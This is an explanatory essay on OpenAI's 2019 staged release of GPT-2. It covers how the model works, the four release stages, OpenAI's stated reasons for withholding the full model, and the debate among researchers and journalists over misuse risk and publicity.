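# OpenAI's 2019 staged release of GPT-2 as a test of judging danger before deployment

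## What was GPT-2, and how was it released?

GPT-2 is a language model, a computer program that produces text. The American AI developer OpenAI announced it on 14 February 2019 but published only a small version that day. It withheld the full model because it feared that people would use it to produce deceptive and abusive text in bulk. Over the next nine months OpenAI published three larger versions, ending with the full model on 5 November 2019, when it reported that it had seen "no strong evidence of misuse so far".

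OpenAI publicly stated a fear about GPT-2, waited, and then released the model, so we can judge its foresight by comparing the fear with what happened. A proper comparison requires knowing what the model could do in 2019 and what exactly OpenAI withheld.

### Predicting the next word

GPT-2 performs one operation. Given a stretch of text, it computes how likely each possible next word is. After "The capital of France is", a well-trained model assigns "Paris" a high probability and "seven" a very low one. Strictly speaking the units are tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and GPT-2 has a vocabulary of 50,257 of them. Radford, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Models are Unsupervised Multitask Learners*, the technical paper that accompanied the announcement, treat the probability of a whole text as a product:

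p(s₁, …, sₙ) = p(s₁) × p(s₂ | s₁) × … × p(sₙ | s₁, …, sₙ₋₁)

Here s₁ is the first token, s₂ is the second, and so on, and the vertical bar means "given". The probability of a passage is the probability of its first token, times that of the second given the first, and so on to the end. A program that can compute these probabilities can also generate text by choosing a next token, adding it to the text and computing again. GPT-2 could take up to 1,024 tokens into account at each step.

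The model calculates these probabilities using many adjustable numbers called parameters. They start with arbitrary values. A training program then runs through an enormous quantity of text, checks what probability the model assigned to each word that came next, and shifts the parameters slightly in the direction that would have raised it. Nobody enters rules of grammar or facts about the world by hand; the parameters come to encode them because this improves the predictions. The number of parameters is a rough measure of a model's size, and the full GPT-2 has about 1.5 billion, more than ten times as many as GPT, OpenAI's previous model. The file of trained values is called the model's weights, and anyone with the weights and suitable hardware can run the model without the developer's permission.

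The researchers wanted to train GPT-2 on web pages that someone had found worth reading, so they collected every outgoing link on the discussion site Reddit that had earned at least three "karma", the site's tally of users' votes. They extracted the text from these 45 million links, removed duplicates and cleaned up the rest. The resulting dataset, which they called WebText, had slightly more than 8 million documents and 40 gigabytes of text. They left out Wikipedia because many standard tests draw on it, and the overlap would have made the results harder to interpret.

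A user steers such a model with a prompt, the opening of a text for the model to continue. GPT-2 was not a chatbot and had no training in following instructions, so users had to write an opening that would naturally lead to the text they wanted. Radford and colleagues obtained summaries by placing "TL;DR:" after a news article, since on the internet that abbreviation ("too long; didn't read") usually precedes a summary. Without that cue, the model's score on a standard measure of summaries fell by 6.4 points.

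The calculation yields only probabilities, so a further step, called sampling, chooses the word. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019) explain the usual settings in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, OpenAI's report on the staged release. Temperature controls randomness. When it is close to zero, the program always takes the most likely word and the text becomes repetitive. Top-k sampling limits the choice to the k most likely words, for instance 40. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, keeps just enough of the most likely words to reach a chosen share of the total probability, so the shortlist grows where many continuations are plausible. These settings are not part of the weights, so the same model can produce better or worse text depending on who runs it and how.

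Fine-tuning changes a finished model's weights by training it further on a smaller set of texts, often with much less data and computing power than building a system from scratch would need. OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-2 on a collection of Amazon reviews and got a version that could write reviews for a given star rating and product category. This demonstration was harmless, but the same ability could clearly also be used for harm.

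### What it did well and badly

OpenAI's announcement, *Better language models and their implications* (2019), gave a mixed account of the model. It described text that felt close to human quality and stayed coherent for a page or more, in whatever style the prompt had set. One sample was a news article about the discovery of talking unicorns. But getting a good result generally took a few tries. About half of the samples were reasonable on subjects that were common in the training text, such as Brexit, Miley Cyrus or *The Lord of the Rings*, and the model could do badly on technical or obscure ones. It repeated itself, changed the subject without warning and sometimes described fires burning under water. OpenAI said it had picked the published samples by hand, but thought they were not too unrepresentative.

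The technical paper includes samples that were not hand-picked, in which the smallest and largest models continue the same passages. Continuing a passage about the monuments of Muslim Spain, the largest model described a victory of "Ferdinand IX" at the Battle of Poitiers in March 1189, a king and a battle that never existed, alongside the correct dates for Saladin's capture of Jerusalem (1187) and the end of the Reconquista (1492). The smallest model produced an emperor of Naples and a King Alfred II of Sweden. Both continuations are partly nonsense, but the largest model's reads much more like a textbook. A hurried reader could easily miss its errors, which matters more to anyone worried about deception than how accurate each one is.

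GPT-2 predicted words well but did poorly on most practical tasks. Alec Radford, the paper's first author, and his colleagues tested it on eight standard collections of text that measure how well a program predicts words. It beat the previous best result on seven of them without any training specific to those collections. It answered only 4.1% of a set of factual questions correctly, compared with 30 to 50% for systems that could look things up. Radford tried a hundred of the questions himself and got 14 right, or 17 by his own more generous count. The model's summaries of news stories scored barely higher than three sentences taken at random from the story. Radford and his colleagues judged it "far from use-able" for practical purposes without further training.

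GPT-2 could translate from French to English, even though the researchers had deliberately removed pages in languages other than English from its training data and a later check found only about 10 megabytes of French. Its translations were poor by the standards of the time but better than those of several systems built to translate without paired examples. Radford and colleagues wrote that this surprised them, although they had built the model and chosen its data. A developer in that position cannot list a model's possible harms just by examining its design.

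### The four releases

OpenAI trained GPT-2 in four sizes, each two to three times as large as the one before, and released them from smallest to largest.

| Date (2019) | Published | Withheld |
|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124-million-parameter model, code for sampling from it, technical paper | The three larger models, the training code, WebText |
| May | 355-million model, samples of text from all four sizes, part of WebText, a simple detector of GPT-2 text | The 774-million and 1.5-billion models, except from selected partners |
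| August | 774-million model, a report on the release, a template agreement for sharing models | The 1.5-billion model, except from partners |
| 5 November | 1.5-billion model, a stronger detector, an updated report | None of the four models |

The release plan took shape over several months, although accounts of the period, including OpenAI's, often describe a single planned process. The February announcement called the decision an experiment and promised to discuss the strategy publicly again in six months, but it set no timetable for the larger models. OpenAI introduced the term "staged release" in its May update, defining it as the gradual release of a family of models over time, with a pause after each to study the effects. By August it had something closer to a schedule, and expected to publish the full model within a few months unless a partner's findings or malicious use of the 774-million-parameter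 version gave it reason not to. In November it noted that others had released larger language models since August, but said it had kept to its plan to give the field a test case of a complete staged release.

The paper's scores on LAMBADA, a test in which the program must use the context of a passage to supply its last word, give a rough idea of how much each step added. From the smallest model to the largest, the scores were 46%, 55%, 60% and 63%. The final doubling in size, which OpenAI held back longest, brought the smallest gain. These scores provide little direct evidence about misuse, such as writing propaganda, but they suggest that the public had most of GPT-2's ability some time before November.

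Some documents from 2019 list the same three smaller models as having 117, 345 and 762 million parameters instead of 124, 355 and 774 million. OpenAI says in a note on its *gpt-2* code page that the counts in its first posts and its paper were wrong. The corrected figures appear from August onwards. The full model's count was corrected from 1,542 to 1,558 million, but OpenAI continued to call it 1.5 billion.

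The note does not identify the error, but a likely source is the table in which a language model stores a row of parameters for every token in its vocabulary. Larger models have longer rows. In the smallest GPT-2, this table accounts for 38.6 million of the 124,439,808 parameters, according to *GPT-2 Parameter Counter*, an online calculator. The corrections to the four counts (7, 10, 12 and 16 million) grow almost in proportion to row length, as they would if someone had left out between nine and ten thousand rows. OpenAI had enlarged the vocabulary for GPT-2, so it may have counted with the old one. The miscount did not affect the models' behaviour.

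### Why publishing weights is final

Weights are a file, and once strangers have copied it, its owner cannot get the copies back. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the evidence written with guidance from more than 100 experts, makes the same point and adds that anyone can download, change and pass on released weights. Hugging Face, a company that hosts models for download, still offers GPT-2.

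In 2019, some of OpenAI's partners received the model under a contract that barred them from giving it to third parties and that either side could end with 30 days' notice. Others could use an interface that returned text while the weights stayed with OpenAI. A developer can cut off either kind of access if something goes wrong, as long as nobody leaks the weights, but it cannot do so after a public download. In 2025, OpenAI published the weights of a language model for the first time since GPT-2, as Goldman (2025) noted in *OpenAI launches its first open model in years*. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) states that a determined attacker could fine-tune the released models for harm, and that the company would then be unable to add protections or revoke access.

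*Beyond the Binary* (2026), a report on policy towards such models, makes the related point that fine-tuning can get around safeguards the developer built in, though GPT-2 had no such safeguards.

A less obvious difficulty is that published weights can become more useful after publication. For example, other researchers developed nucleus sampling after the February announcement, and Solaiman and colleagues thought it might make GPT-2's text more credible to readers without any change to the model. Anyone deciding whether to publish weights is therefore also deciding whether to make them available for use with methods that do not exist yet.

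OpenAI could release the full model at any time, as it did in November, but it could not have undone a release. An unsure developer therefore has some reason to wait, even if it thinks serious harm is unlikely, provided that waiting has few drawbacks. In a staged release, the developer puts out a weaker model first and tries to learn from what people do with it. This works only if people's use of the weaker model is a good guide to how they would use the stronger one. If some harmful use becomes practical only once the text reaches a certain quality, several months without reported misuse of a small model are poor evidence about a large one.

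In February 2019 OpenAI had little evidence for judging GPT-2's danger beyond the model, some samples and a list of things that people might do with them. It had no record of what had happened when anyone released a text generator of this quality. OpenAI wrote of its decision that "we are not sure that it is the right decision today". The case tests how well a developer can judge danger when nothing like its product has been released before.

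## Why did OpenAI withhold the full model?

OpenAI did not set out its reasons as a formal argument. They appear piecemeal in the February announcement, in an interview that three of its staff gave that day, and in what employees later told a researcher. Put together, they amount to roughly this:

1. GPT-2 can write text that readers might take for a person's, and its user can steer the subject and style.
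2. Such text makes deception and abuse cheaper.
3. Some people would use the model for those purposes if they had its weights.
4. Withholding the weights would keep the model from them for a useful length of time.
5. The harm prevented would outweigh what researchers and honest users lost by waiting.

OpenAI could check the first premise internally, and nearly all the evidence it published concerns that premise. The other four depend largely on what people outside OpenAI would do, which it knew much less about.

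### The four feared uses

In the announcement, OpenAI imagined four ways in which people might misuse models like GPT-2:

- writing misleading news articles
- impersonating other people online
- mass-producing abusive or fake posts for social media
- mass-producing spam and phishing messages (phishing tricks people into handing over passwords or money)

It added that there might be others it could not yet foresee.

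People were already doing all four without GPT-2. OpenAI pointed to groups, some of them political, that used bots, fake accounts and dedicated teams to harass people online. It worried that text generators, together with recent advances in fake images, audio and video, would make fake content and disinformation campaigns cheaper. Miles Brundage, who worked on policy at OpenAI, emphasized speed in 80,000 Hours' *Askell, Brundage & Clark on whether policy has a hope*, a podcast interview recorded on the day of the announcement. He was impressed that GPT-2 wrote coherently, but also that it could do so faster and in greater quantity than any human.

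How much cheaper text helps a disinformation campaign depends on how much of its budget goes to writing, which OpenAI did not estimate. If writers take up a tenth of the budget, free text saves at most a tenth. The campaign also needs accounts that look genuine and an audience that pays attention, which a text generator does not supply.

The four uses also require different things of the text, so a model could be useful for spam and nearly useless for impersonation. A spammer needs only a tiny response rate, so a model that often writes nonsense may still be good enough. A fake news article has to stay coherent for a page, but a person can write one fairly quickly, so the model mainly helps someone who wants hundreds of them. Impersonating someone well enough to fool their friends takes true personal details, and GPT-2 tended to make details up.

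The four uses OpenAI feared also reflected what was new about GPT-2. Shevlane's *The Artefacts of Intelligence*, an Oxford doctoral thesis based on 42 interviews with people in AI research, points out that language models can also help with surveillance, for example by sorting large numbers of messages. But existing models, such as Google's BERT, could already do that about as well, so withholding GPT-2 would have made little difference to surveillance. Few if any public models could write as coherently as GPT-2. The four uses were therefore not necessarily the worst things people could do with language models.

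They are also hard to score as predictions because OpenAI did not say who would do these things, how often or by when. One student posting one fake article would literally fulfil the first, but nobody would think that justified withholding the model. Timing is a particular problem. *GPT-2 five years later* (Willison, 2024) quotes a 2024 essay by Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of the release, who reflected that one can be right about what is coming and still be unlikely to get the date right.

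### The evidence OpenAI had

The published samples are decent evidence for the first premise, since they show that GPT-2 could sometimes produce a convincing page. They are much weaker evidence that it could do so "at scale", the phrase OpenAI used in explaining its decision, because OpenAI had picked them by hand and said that a good one usually took a few tries. Someone who wanted a usable article would not have to write it, but would have to generate several and read them all. A fully automatic system would publish the failures along with the successes. OpenAI also reported no experiment in which readers tried to tell GPT-2's text from human writing, though such experiments came later in the year.

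OpenAI staff formed their views of GPT-2 by playing with it. Shevlane interviewed a senior member of the company, whom he calls Cameron, about the months before the announcement. Colleagues described the model as "deep fakes for text" and were unsure whether to worry. Some told Cameron not to release it before the American midterm elections of November 2018, and another employee recalled that misinformation on Facebook was on people's minds. The model improved as training went on. Around the turn of the year, Cameron sat in an airport generating fake news about Theresa May and Brexit, and about Miley Cyrus shoplifting, and posted the results to colleagues, who were alarmed. He recalled that staff were careful not to cherry-pick the samples they shared internally, and that he told people which ones had come out on the first try.

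I think this deserves some weight. These people had seen far more of GPT-2's output than anyone else, including the bad output, and they knew how much better it was than earlier systems. But surprise at a model's fluency is a poor guide to what a spammer would do with it. Cameron was also looking back on a decision he had supported.

The Amazon review generator was the only demonstration OpenAI described that came close to a misuse. People already pay for fake reviews, and the demonstration indicated that a modest amount of further training (fine-tuning) could turn GPT-2 into a tool for one narrow job. This supports the claim that users could steer the model. OpenAI did not report whether shoppers believed the reviews, whether Amazon's filters would have caught them, or how the cost compared with paying people to write them. It said in the same announcement that it had not yet done thorough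 experiments with fine-tuning.

For the second and third premises, OpenAI relied mostly on general reasoning, much of which came from *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence*, a 2018 report by Brundage and co-authors from Oxford, Cambridge, OpenAI and elsewhere. As Shevlane recounts, they argued that AI is dual-use, meaning that the same system can serve good and bad ends. A drone that delivers packages, for example, is not very different from one that delivers explosives. They also warned that new methods spread quickly, since other researchers often reproduce them within days or weeks. These arguments give a reason to consider misuse before publishing, but they apply to many AI systems and don't show whether GPT-2 was one of the dangerous ones.

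The rapid spread of methods also weakens the fourth premise. OpenAI accepted that some researchers could reproduce GPT-2, and claimed only that its approach would limit how many organisations did so at first and give the field more time to discuss the implications. Even this was a guess, since Solaiman and colleagues later wrote that OpenAI had not known before the announcement whether or how soon other laboratories would publish similar systems.

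OpenAI could also have taken the gentler step of publishing the full model under a licence that forbade misuse. The small model's licence asked people to use GPT-2 responsibly and to label its text, but Shevlane found no sign that OpenAI ever tried to enforce this. Another member of the policy team, whom he calls Robin, told him that the company had considered such licences but could not enforce them everywhere, for instance against authoritarian governments. They would presumably do little against anonymous spammers either.

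### The missing numbers

A simple inequality brings out what the argument lacked. Let p₁ be the probability of serious misuse if the developer publishes the weights, and p₀ the probability if it withholds them. Let H be the harm that such misuse would do, and C the cost of waiting, which includes delayed research and useful products that nobody builds. Then withholding is worthwhile if

(p₁ − p₀) × H > C

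OpenAI did not publish even a rough estimate of any of these four quantities. It named some possible benefits of language models (writing assistants, better dialogue agents, translation, speech recognition) but did not estimate how much would be lost by delaying the release.

The counterfactual effect of withholding, p₁ − p₀, is easy to overlook and can be small even when the danger is large. As an invented example, suppose serious misuse has a 10% chance if OpenAI publishes and an 8% chance if it doesn't, because someone else will probably publish a similar model. Withholding then removes only two percentage points of risk. Most of OpenAI's evidence concerned what GPT-2 could do, which matters for p₁ but is little help in estimating p₀.

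OpenAI also set no threshold of risk for deciding whether to withhold or publish a model, and no test that would trigger release. The February announcement did not commit OpenAI to eventually publishing the full model, and readers could not have told from it what would change OpenAI's mind. A reliable detector, a rival's release, or six months without a known case of misuse might have been enough.

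In OpenAI's defence, it had no earlier cases from which to calculate a frequency, so any probability would have been largely a guess. Solaiman and colleagues admitted that the company had been "unsure about how to best characterize such risks". OpenAI also had some reason to act before it had good estimates, because published weights cannot be recalled. Brundage alluded to this in the interview when he said that the ease of copying a trained system has implications for how to release it.

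I don't think this excuses giving no numbers. The decision already depended on a guess that the danger was large enough to justify withholding the model, and writing the guess down would not have made it less reliable. If OpenAI had said, for example, that it saw a 20% chance of a documented disinformation campaign using GPT-2 within a year of release, we could compare that with what happened. We would need a series of such forecasts, over several models, to learn much about OpenAI's calibration. The argument from irreversibility also needs a rule for when to stop withholding, since release would be just as irreversible after nine months or nine years.

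### Practising for more dangerous models

OpenAI also wanted to get AI researchers used to the idea of withholding some of their work. At the time, researchers normally published a paper and then put the code, and often the trained model, online for anyone to use. In 2018, Brundage and his co-authors had asked whether researchers should sometimes delay or forgo publication for security reasons, but left the question open. One of the co-authors, who worked at OpenAI, told Shevlane that on publication norms "talk is cheap" and that doing something was harder.

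In its Charter, a statement of principles adopted soon after that report, OpenAI said that it published most of its research but expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The Charter is mainly about artificial general intelligence, which it defines as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. GPT-2 was not such a system, but OpenAI quoted that expectation in the announcement and suggested that GPT-2 might be an early instance of such concerns.

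OpenAI had stated a general policy before it had to decide whether to release GPT-2, so it didn't invent the principle to suit the model. But it was also looking for an occasion to apply the policy, and a lab in that position may be too quick to find one. Shevlane's interviews support both points. He concludes that OpenAI needed a way to handle GPT-2 and was also looking for a problem that caution about releasing models could solve.

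OpenAI was fairly open about the second motive in its announcement. It called both the decision and its public discussion of it an experiment, said it was unsure the decision was right, and argued that the field would eventually have to deal with publication norms. It hoped GPT-2 would serve as a case study, and mentioned biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields that had long debated when to publish. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Brundage said that other researchers had withheld results before, but that OpenAI was new in explicitly citing misuse, explaining itself in public and trying to set a norm for other laboratories. His colleague Amanda Askell, also interviewed, stressed that OpenAI was being honest about its intentions, so that people who disagreed could at least see how it had reached its decision.

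Clark compared the announcement to a lawn-mower company telling the press that its mower sometimes drips oil on the grass, which most companies would not lead with. He hypothesized that journalists thought the flaws of new technology got too little coverage, and that giving them such a story might lead to a better discussion. He was talking about publicity rather than the size of the risk, but his comparison was strikingly mild, more so than much of the press coverage.

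The second motive is more prominent in Shevlane's interviews. Cameron said that OpenAI wanted to withhold the model both because of possible misuse and as "a symbolic thing", and Robin also mentioned some symbolism. Cameron said that progress was fast, and that if researchers did not start changing their norms now, "when it will seem like a big joke", they would not be ready in five years, when it would be very important.

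Competition affected the timing. In January 2019 Google researchers published a post about Transformer-XL, a related design for language models, and listed "generating realistic, long articles" among its exciting potential applications. Cameron took this as a sign that others would soon be discussing such systems, and thought OpenAI should try to frame the subject first. That reasoning is consistent with both a sincere wish to set a precedent, which would carry less weight once someone else had published, and an ordinary wish for influence. Outsiders could not easily distinguish between these motives.

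Journalist Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI* covers the internal dispute. According to an unsigned summary of the book on Pedro Doria's wiki, GPT-2 also produced conspiracy theories and hateful text, and outputs like these set off OpenAI's first major fight over secrecy. In its account, Clark and Dario Amodei, who co-wrote the announcement, argued against full release because people might use the model for propaganda and spam, and because the company needed to establish norms before models became much stronger. The summary describes the decision as both principled and performative. It is weak evidence because it is second-hand, but the two reasons it gives match what Shevlane heard.

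Withholding a model that turns out to be harmless is a mistake if the only aim is to prevent harm, but someone who wants to practise might prefer a fairly harmless model because errors would do little damage. OpenAI said it kept to its plan until November to give the field a test case, which fits the aim of practice. Preventing harm can hardly explain the last part of the delay, since others had already published larger models by then.

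This makes it hard to infer from the decision how dangerous OpenAI thought GPT-2 was. If we add the value of practice, N, to the inequality, it becomes

(p₁ − p₀) × H + N > C

If the potential harm is severe enough, withholding makes sense even when the chance of harm is tiny. OpenAI might have made the same decision in February whether it put the chance of serious misuse at 1% or 40%. Finding no misuse afterwards would not show which estimate it held, because even at 40%, no misuse was the more likely outcome. The balance between OpenAI's motives was still disputed in 2025, when Brundage, who had by then left, accused the company of rewriting this history (Fortune, 2025).

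### The factors behind the May release

In May, when it published the 355-million-parameter model, OpenAI for the first time listed seven of the factors it had considered. Some were much easier to measure than others.

| Factor | What OpenAI could measure | What it had to judge |
|---|---|---|
| How easily various users could generate coherent text with each model size | The share of usable samples, and readers' ratings of them | How skilled the likely misusers were |
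| The role of humans in producing the text | The time people spend selecting and editing, with and without the model | How much effort a real campaign would put in |
| The likelihood and timing of replication and publication by others | The approximate cost of training a similar model | Other groups' plans |
| Evidence of actual use, and experts' inferences about uses nobody could observe | Public posts, code and products | Anything done in secret |
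| Proofs of concept, such as the review generator | Whether a given misuse is possible | Whether anyone would bother |
| Demand for the models for beneficial purposes | The number of users and applications | How much those applications were worth |
| The views of stakeholders and experts | How far they agreed | Whether they were right |

The first two factors were the most promising because OpenAI and its partners could test them with ordinary experiments, and because they bear directly on whether GPT-2 makes deception easier. Solaiman and colleagues later suggested a good measure, the time and expertise needed to produce a given amount of text of a certain quality with and without a model. But they also wrote that it was unclear how to compare the potential for misuse of two models with different strengths, especially once people fine-tune them.

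The fourth factor is harder to judge, because the most capable misusers are the least visible. Forum posts about spam are easy to find, but a state-backed group can test a model privately without leaving a trace. Solaiman and colleagues thought such groups were the most likely to have both the resources and the motivation to misuse GPT-2, and that governments and specialist companies were better placed to track them. OpenAI was therefore best able to observe the people who worried it least. Experts could make informed guesses about the others, but OpenAI did not publish any as probabilities.

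Replication and demand are reasons to publish however harmful the model may be, so they don't measure its danger. If others are about to publish an equivalent, p₀ rises and withholding achieves less. If many people want the model for good purposes, C is higher. OpenAI did appeal to replication in May, saying that many groups could already train something comparable to the 355-million-parameter model. It also judged that this model carried more risk of misuse than the smallest one and substantially less than the full one, but that ranking doesn't show whether the risk was acceptable.

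OpenAI did not explain how it combined the seven factors, so two people could have agreed about every row of the table and still disagreed about whether to publish. OpenAI said it remained uncertain about some of the factors and promised to share its "heuristics for release decisions" at the six-month mark. In February it had withheld the full model without evidence that anyone had misused it, but by August it planned to publish the model unless it found a reason not to. In their November report, Solaiman and colleagues gave reasons for publishing but no rule for weighing them. They wrote that OpenAI had found it difficult to weigh harms and benefits before publication, and that the field urgently needed principled frameworks for doing so.

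## How did researchers and the press react in 2019?

In February 2019, newspapers reported that OpenAI had built a text generator too dangerous to release. Many researchers replied that GPT-2 was an ordinary step forward and that OpenAI wanted attention, while others thought its caution sensible. Synced (2019), a news site covering AI, described researchers' response as mixed on the first day. Most people were arguing from the same few published samples, because OpenAI had given no estimate of the risk and very few outsiders had tried the full model.

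### From "not releasing" to "too dangerous"

OpenAI wrote in its announcement that "we are not releasing the trained model" because of its concerns about malicious applications. The word "dangerous" does not appear in the post.

Headlines described GPT-2 as dangerous almost at once. Zachary Lipton, a machine-learning researcher, picked out two early ones in a 2019 post on his blog *Approximately Correct*. Wired had called GPT-2 "The AI Text Generator That's Too Dangerous to Make Public", and The Guardian had told readers to brace for the robot apocalypse. On 15 February The Independent published Cockburn's *AI text generator too dangerous to release, say creators* (2019), which attributed the judgement to OpenAI. The article quotes OpenAI several times, but none of the quotations contains the phrase "too dangerous to release". BBC News published Lee's *Researchers create ‘malicious’ writing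 AI* (2019), whose headline applied "malicious" to the program, although OpenAI had used the word for what people might do with it. A website that reposted the story added its own title, "This AI Fake Text May Be Too Dangerous".

When OpenAI published the full model in November, The Verge's headline still presented "too dangerous to share" as OpenAI's own phrase. Slashdot also ran the headline, *OpenAI Has Published the Text-Generating AI it Said Was Too Dangerous To Share*.

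An employee may have used those words to a reporter, but none of these articles quotes an employee using them. OpenAI later objected to the idea behind them too. According to The Next Web's *Who’s afraid of OpenAI’s big bad text generator?*, OpenAI hadn't meant to tell journalists that it knew this model was dangerous. It just wasn't completely sure the model was safe, and its concerns were more about text generators in general.

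"Too dangerous to release" is a natural way to say that a company is holding back a product for fear of misuse, and OpenAI could probably have seen that paraphrase coming. Walker's *AI research firm holds back on release of text generator* (2019), in the trade paper Press Gazette, showed that more careful wording was possible. The difference matters for judging OpenAI's foresight, because many people remember it as making a bolder forecast than it did. A harmless release would count heavily against the claim that GPT-2 was too dangerous to release, but almost any outcome is compatible with OpenAI's weaker claim that it was not sure the model was safe.

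### Early access for journalists

Before the announcement, OpenAI emailed selected journalists under embargo, a normal practice in which they agree to publish nothing until a set time. Some reporters also got to try the model, and not all the samples they published were flattering. VentureBeat's *OpenAI let us generate text with an AI model* includes a rambling passage about a phone that "gets dirty easily".

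Some researchers resented being left out. Matt Gardner, who works on language processing, tweeted that no researchers he knew of had seen the large model, although journalists had, and concluded that OpenAI "intentionally blew it up". OpenAI had consulted some outsiders, and in its post it thanked several people for comments on drafts, including Sam Bowman, a language-processing researcher, and Ryan Calo, a law professor. But they could not check what the model does by reading a draft, and OpenAI did not name any outside researcher in the post who had tested it.

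Because of the embargo, the big stories appeared at the same time as OpenAI's post, before any independent expert could try the model and comment on it. Lipton thought OpenAI had probably orchestrated this, and described how other outlets then paraphrased the first articles until nearly every news site had a version. The Next Web focused more on the contents of the email, about half of which concerned GPT-2 and half the ethics of releasing such models. It considered these two separate stories, and thought that once OpenAI combined them, coverage of the decision to withhold the model displaced coverage of the research.

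It is hard to say how much of the coverage was due to early access, since an AI laboratory co-founded by Elon Musk that refused to publish its work would have made news anyway. The articles were better than their headlines. Cockburn mentioned that the famous unicorn story had reportedly taken ten attempts, and Lee remarked that by worrying about fake news, OpenAI was also admitting that its system's output was unreliable.

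### Was GPT-2 good enough to do harm?

Yann LeCun, Facebook's chief AI scientist, joked on Twitter that every new human could also be used to generate fake news, and asked whether we should stop making babies. He labelled this as trolling, but the joke has a serious point. People can already deceive each other without help, so keeping a new tool secret is worthwhile only if it adds a good deal to that ability.

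Hugh Zhang, a Stanford researcher who edited the online magazine The Gradient, argued the case more fully there in *OpenAI: Please Open Source Your Language Model*. He found contradictions in the unicorn sample. The animals seem to have one horn at first but later have four, and the story describes a two-century-old mystery about animals that scientists have only just found. Zhang also thought the prompt made the model look better than it was, since nonsense is less noticeable in a story that starts with English-speaking unicorns. He concluded that none of OpenAI's samples was good enough for a malicious user to use directly.

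Part of Zhang's evidence was wrong because he had linked to the wrong page of unselected samples. After Alec Radford of OpenAI pointed this out, Zhang added a correction saying that the right samples were much closer in quality to the hand-picked stories, but he kept his conclusion.

Eric Zelikman, a Stanford student, replied in the same magazine, The Gradient, with *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model*. He was most worried about astroturfing, the faking of grassroots support for a cause. Astroturfing needs thousands of short comments that all differ a little, so it hardly matters if the model becomes incoherent after a page. He cited a flood of fake comments supporting the American telecoms regulator when it scrapped its net neutrality rules. Those comments were recognizable as fake because nearly all of them followed the same format. He argued that GPT-2 would let a campaign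 vary its comments without paying people to write them.

This answers Zhang's point about coherence, because inconsistencies like the unicorns' extra horns don't matter in a two-line comment. It does not show that astroturfing would become easy, since the comments would still have to come from accounts that passed as real. Zelikman himself expected checks on users' identity and activity to help for a while.

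The two sides could also point to different test results, though neither result measures whether readers believe the model's text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between, so lower is better. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting a passage's last word, GPT-2 reduced the best perplexity from 99 to 8.6, compared with 1 or 2 for people. On WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles, it reduced the best perplexity only from 18.3 to 17.48. Zelikman considered the LAMBADA result a real advance in handling long passages, but accepted that the method was close to existing ones and that most of the gain came from more data and computing power.

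Some sceptics changed their minds when they could try a larger version. In February, The Next Web had called GPT-2's output "impressive, not terrifying". In August, after one of its writers used the newly updated model, it published *This AI-powered text generator is the scariest thing I’ve ever seen*. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell (2019), in *Can a Computer Ever Learn to Talk?*, thought the "too dangerous" headline "overwrought". She then gave the 774-million-parameter model the false statement that vaccines cause autism, and it produced a fluent argument with links to two real scientific papers, neither about vaccines or autism. She began to see why OpenAI had hesitated, although she had needed several attempts and the passage contradicted itself. Like OpenAI's staff, both writers were reacting to how the text read and had no evidence of how it would affect other people.

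### The comparison with Photoshop

Zhang's second argument would hold even if the text were perfect. He divided risky technologies into destructive ones, such as nuclear weapons, and deceptive ones, such as faked photographs. Knowing about nuclear weapons does not protect anyone from fallout, so governments have to restrict access to them. But a deceptive technology loses most of its power once people know about it. Stalin could have his enemies removed from photographs because few people then knew that photographs could be altered. Photoshop later let even schoolchildren do the same, but it did relatively little harm to society because everyone had heard of it. Zhang expected fake text to lose its power in the same way.

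Zelikman replied that text is different because people tell each other most things in words. Pictures online usually support a written or spoken claim, so someone who distrusts the picture can fall back on the words. If the words may be fake as well, there is less to fall back on. He considered three ways of adapting and disliked them all:

- Sites could verify who their users are, but this would cost people their anonymity, and by his figures Twitter had verified only about 0.1% of its users.
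- People could listen only to those they trust, but this would create echo chambers and could not work on an open forum.
- People could write longer and more complex posts, but few want to write an essay in a comment, and better models would soon catch up.

Zhang's comparison works best for a fake that has to persuade by itself, such as a forged photograph or a false news report. It works less well for astroturfing, because a reader who knows that comments may be fake still can't tell which ones are. If she ignores them all, the real ones lose their influence too.

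Both sides wanted the public to become more sceptical, and OpenAI had written in February that people would need to be more sceptical of text they found online. They disagreed about whether people could learn this without having the model. Zhang thought that open code reached audiences who would never read a research blog, and gave the example of a popular website that displays computer-generated faces. OpenAI's announcement had reached a very large audience without the weights, although many of those people came away with the exaggerated headline.

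### Was the announcement publicity?

François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, was among those who called the announcement a publicity stunt and fear-mongering, according to VentureBeat's *Experts say OpenAI’s controversial model is a potential threat to society*. Anima Anandkumar, a Caltech professor and director of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, called the decision "Malicious BS" in a tweet. Lipton reported that she accused OpenAI of using the danger as clickbait.

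Jack Clark replied to her on Twitter that OpenAI was worried about impersonation and fake news. He told others that part of the idea was to have this argument, and that it raised good questions, such as who should assess the risks of a system whose abilities only show up in testing.

Lipton found it plausible that the fake articles had really alarmed OpenAI's staff, but he also thought the company habitually promoted immature work through its blog and played up the safety angle. When a reader of his post objected that OpenAI had openly said it wanted to start a discussion and gain time, he answered that "a PR stunt is the wrong vehicle" for a serious discussion.

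*Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI's GPT-2* (Howard, 2019) defended the attention GPT-2 received. Jeremy Howard, a co-founder of the AI teaching and research group fast.ai, had helped develop some of the methods behind such models and had been warning about their misuse for some time. He wrote that few people had listened until OpenAI showed them what was possible. Researchers saw nothing new in the method, but every layperson he had talked to was amazed.

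The charge of publicity-seeking has little bearing on whether GPT-2 was dangerous, since OpenAI could have wanted attention and still been right about the risk. The better complaint was that it had offered so little analysis. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, pointed out that OpenAI had published only a bulleted list of general risks rather than a rigorous assessment.

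### Who lost by the secrecy?

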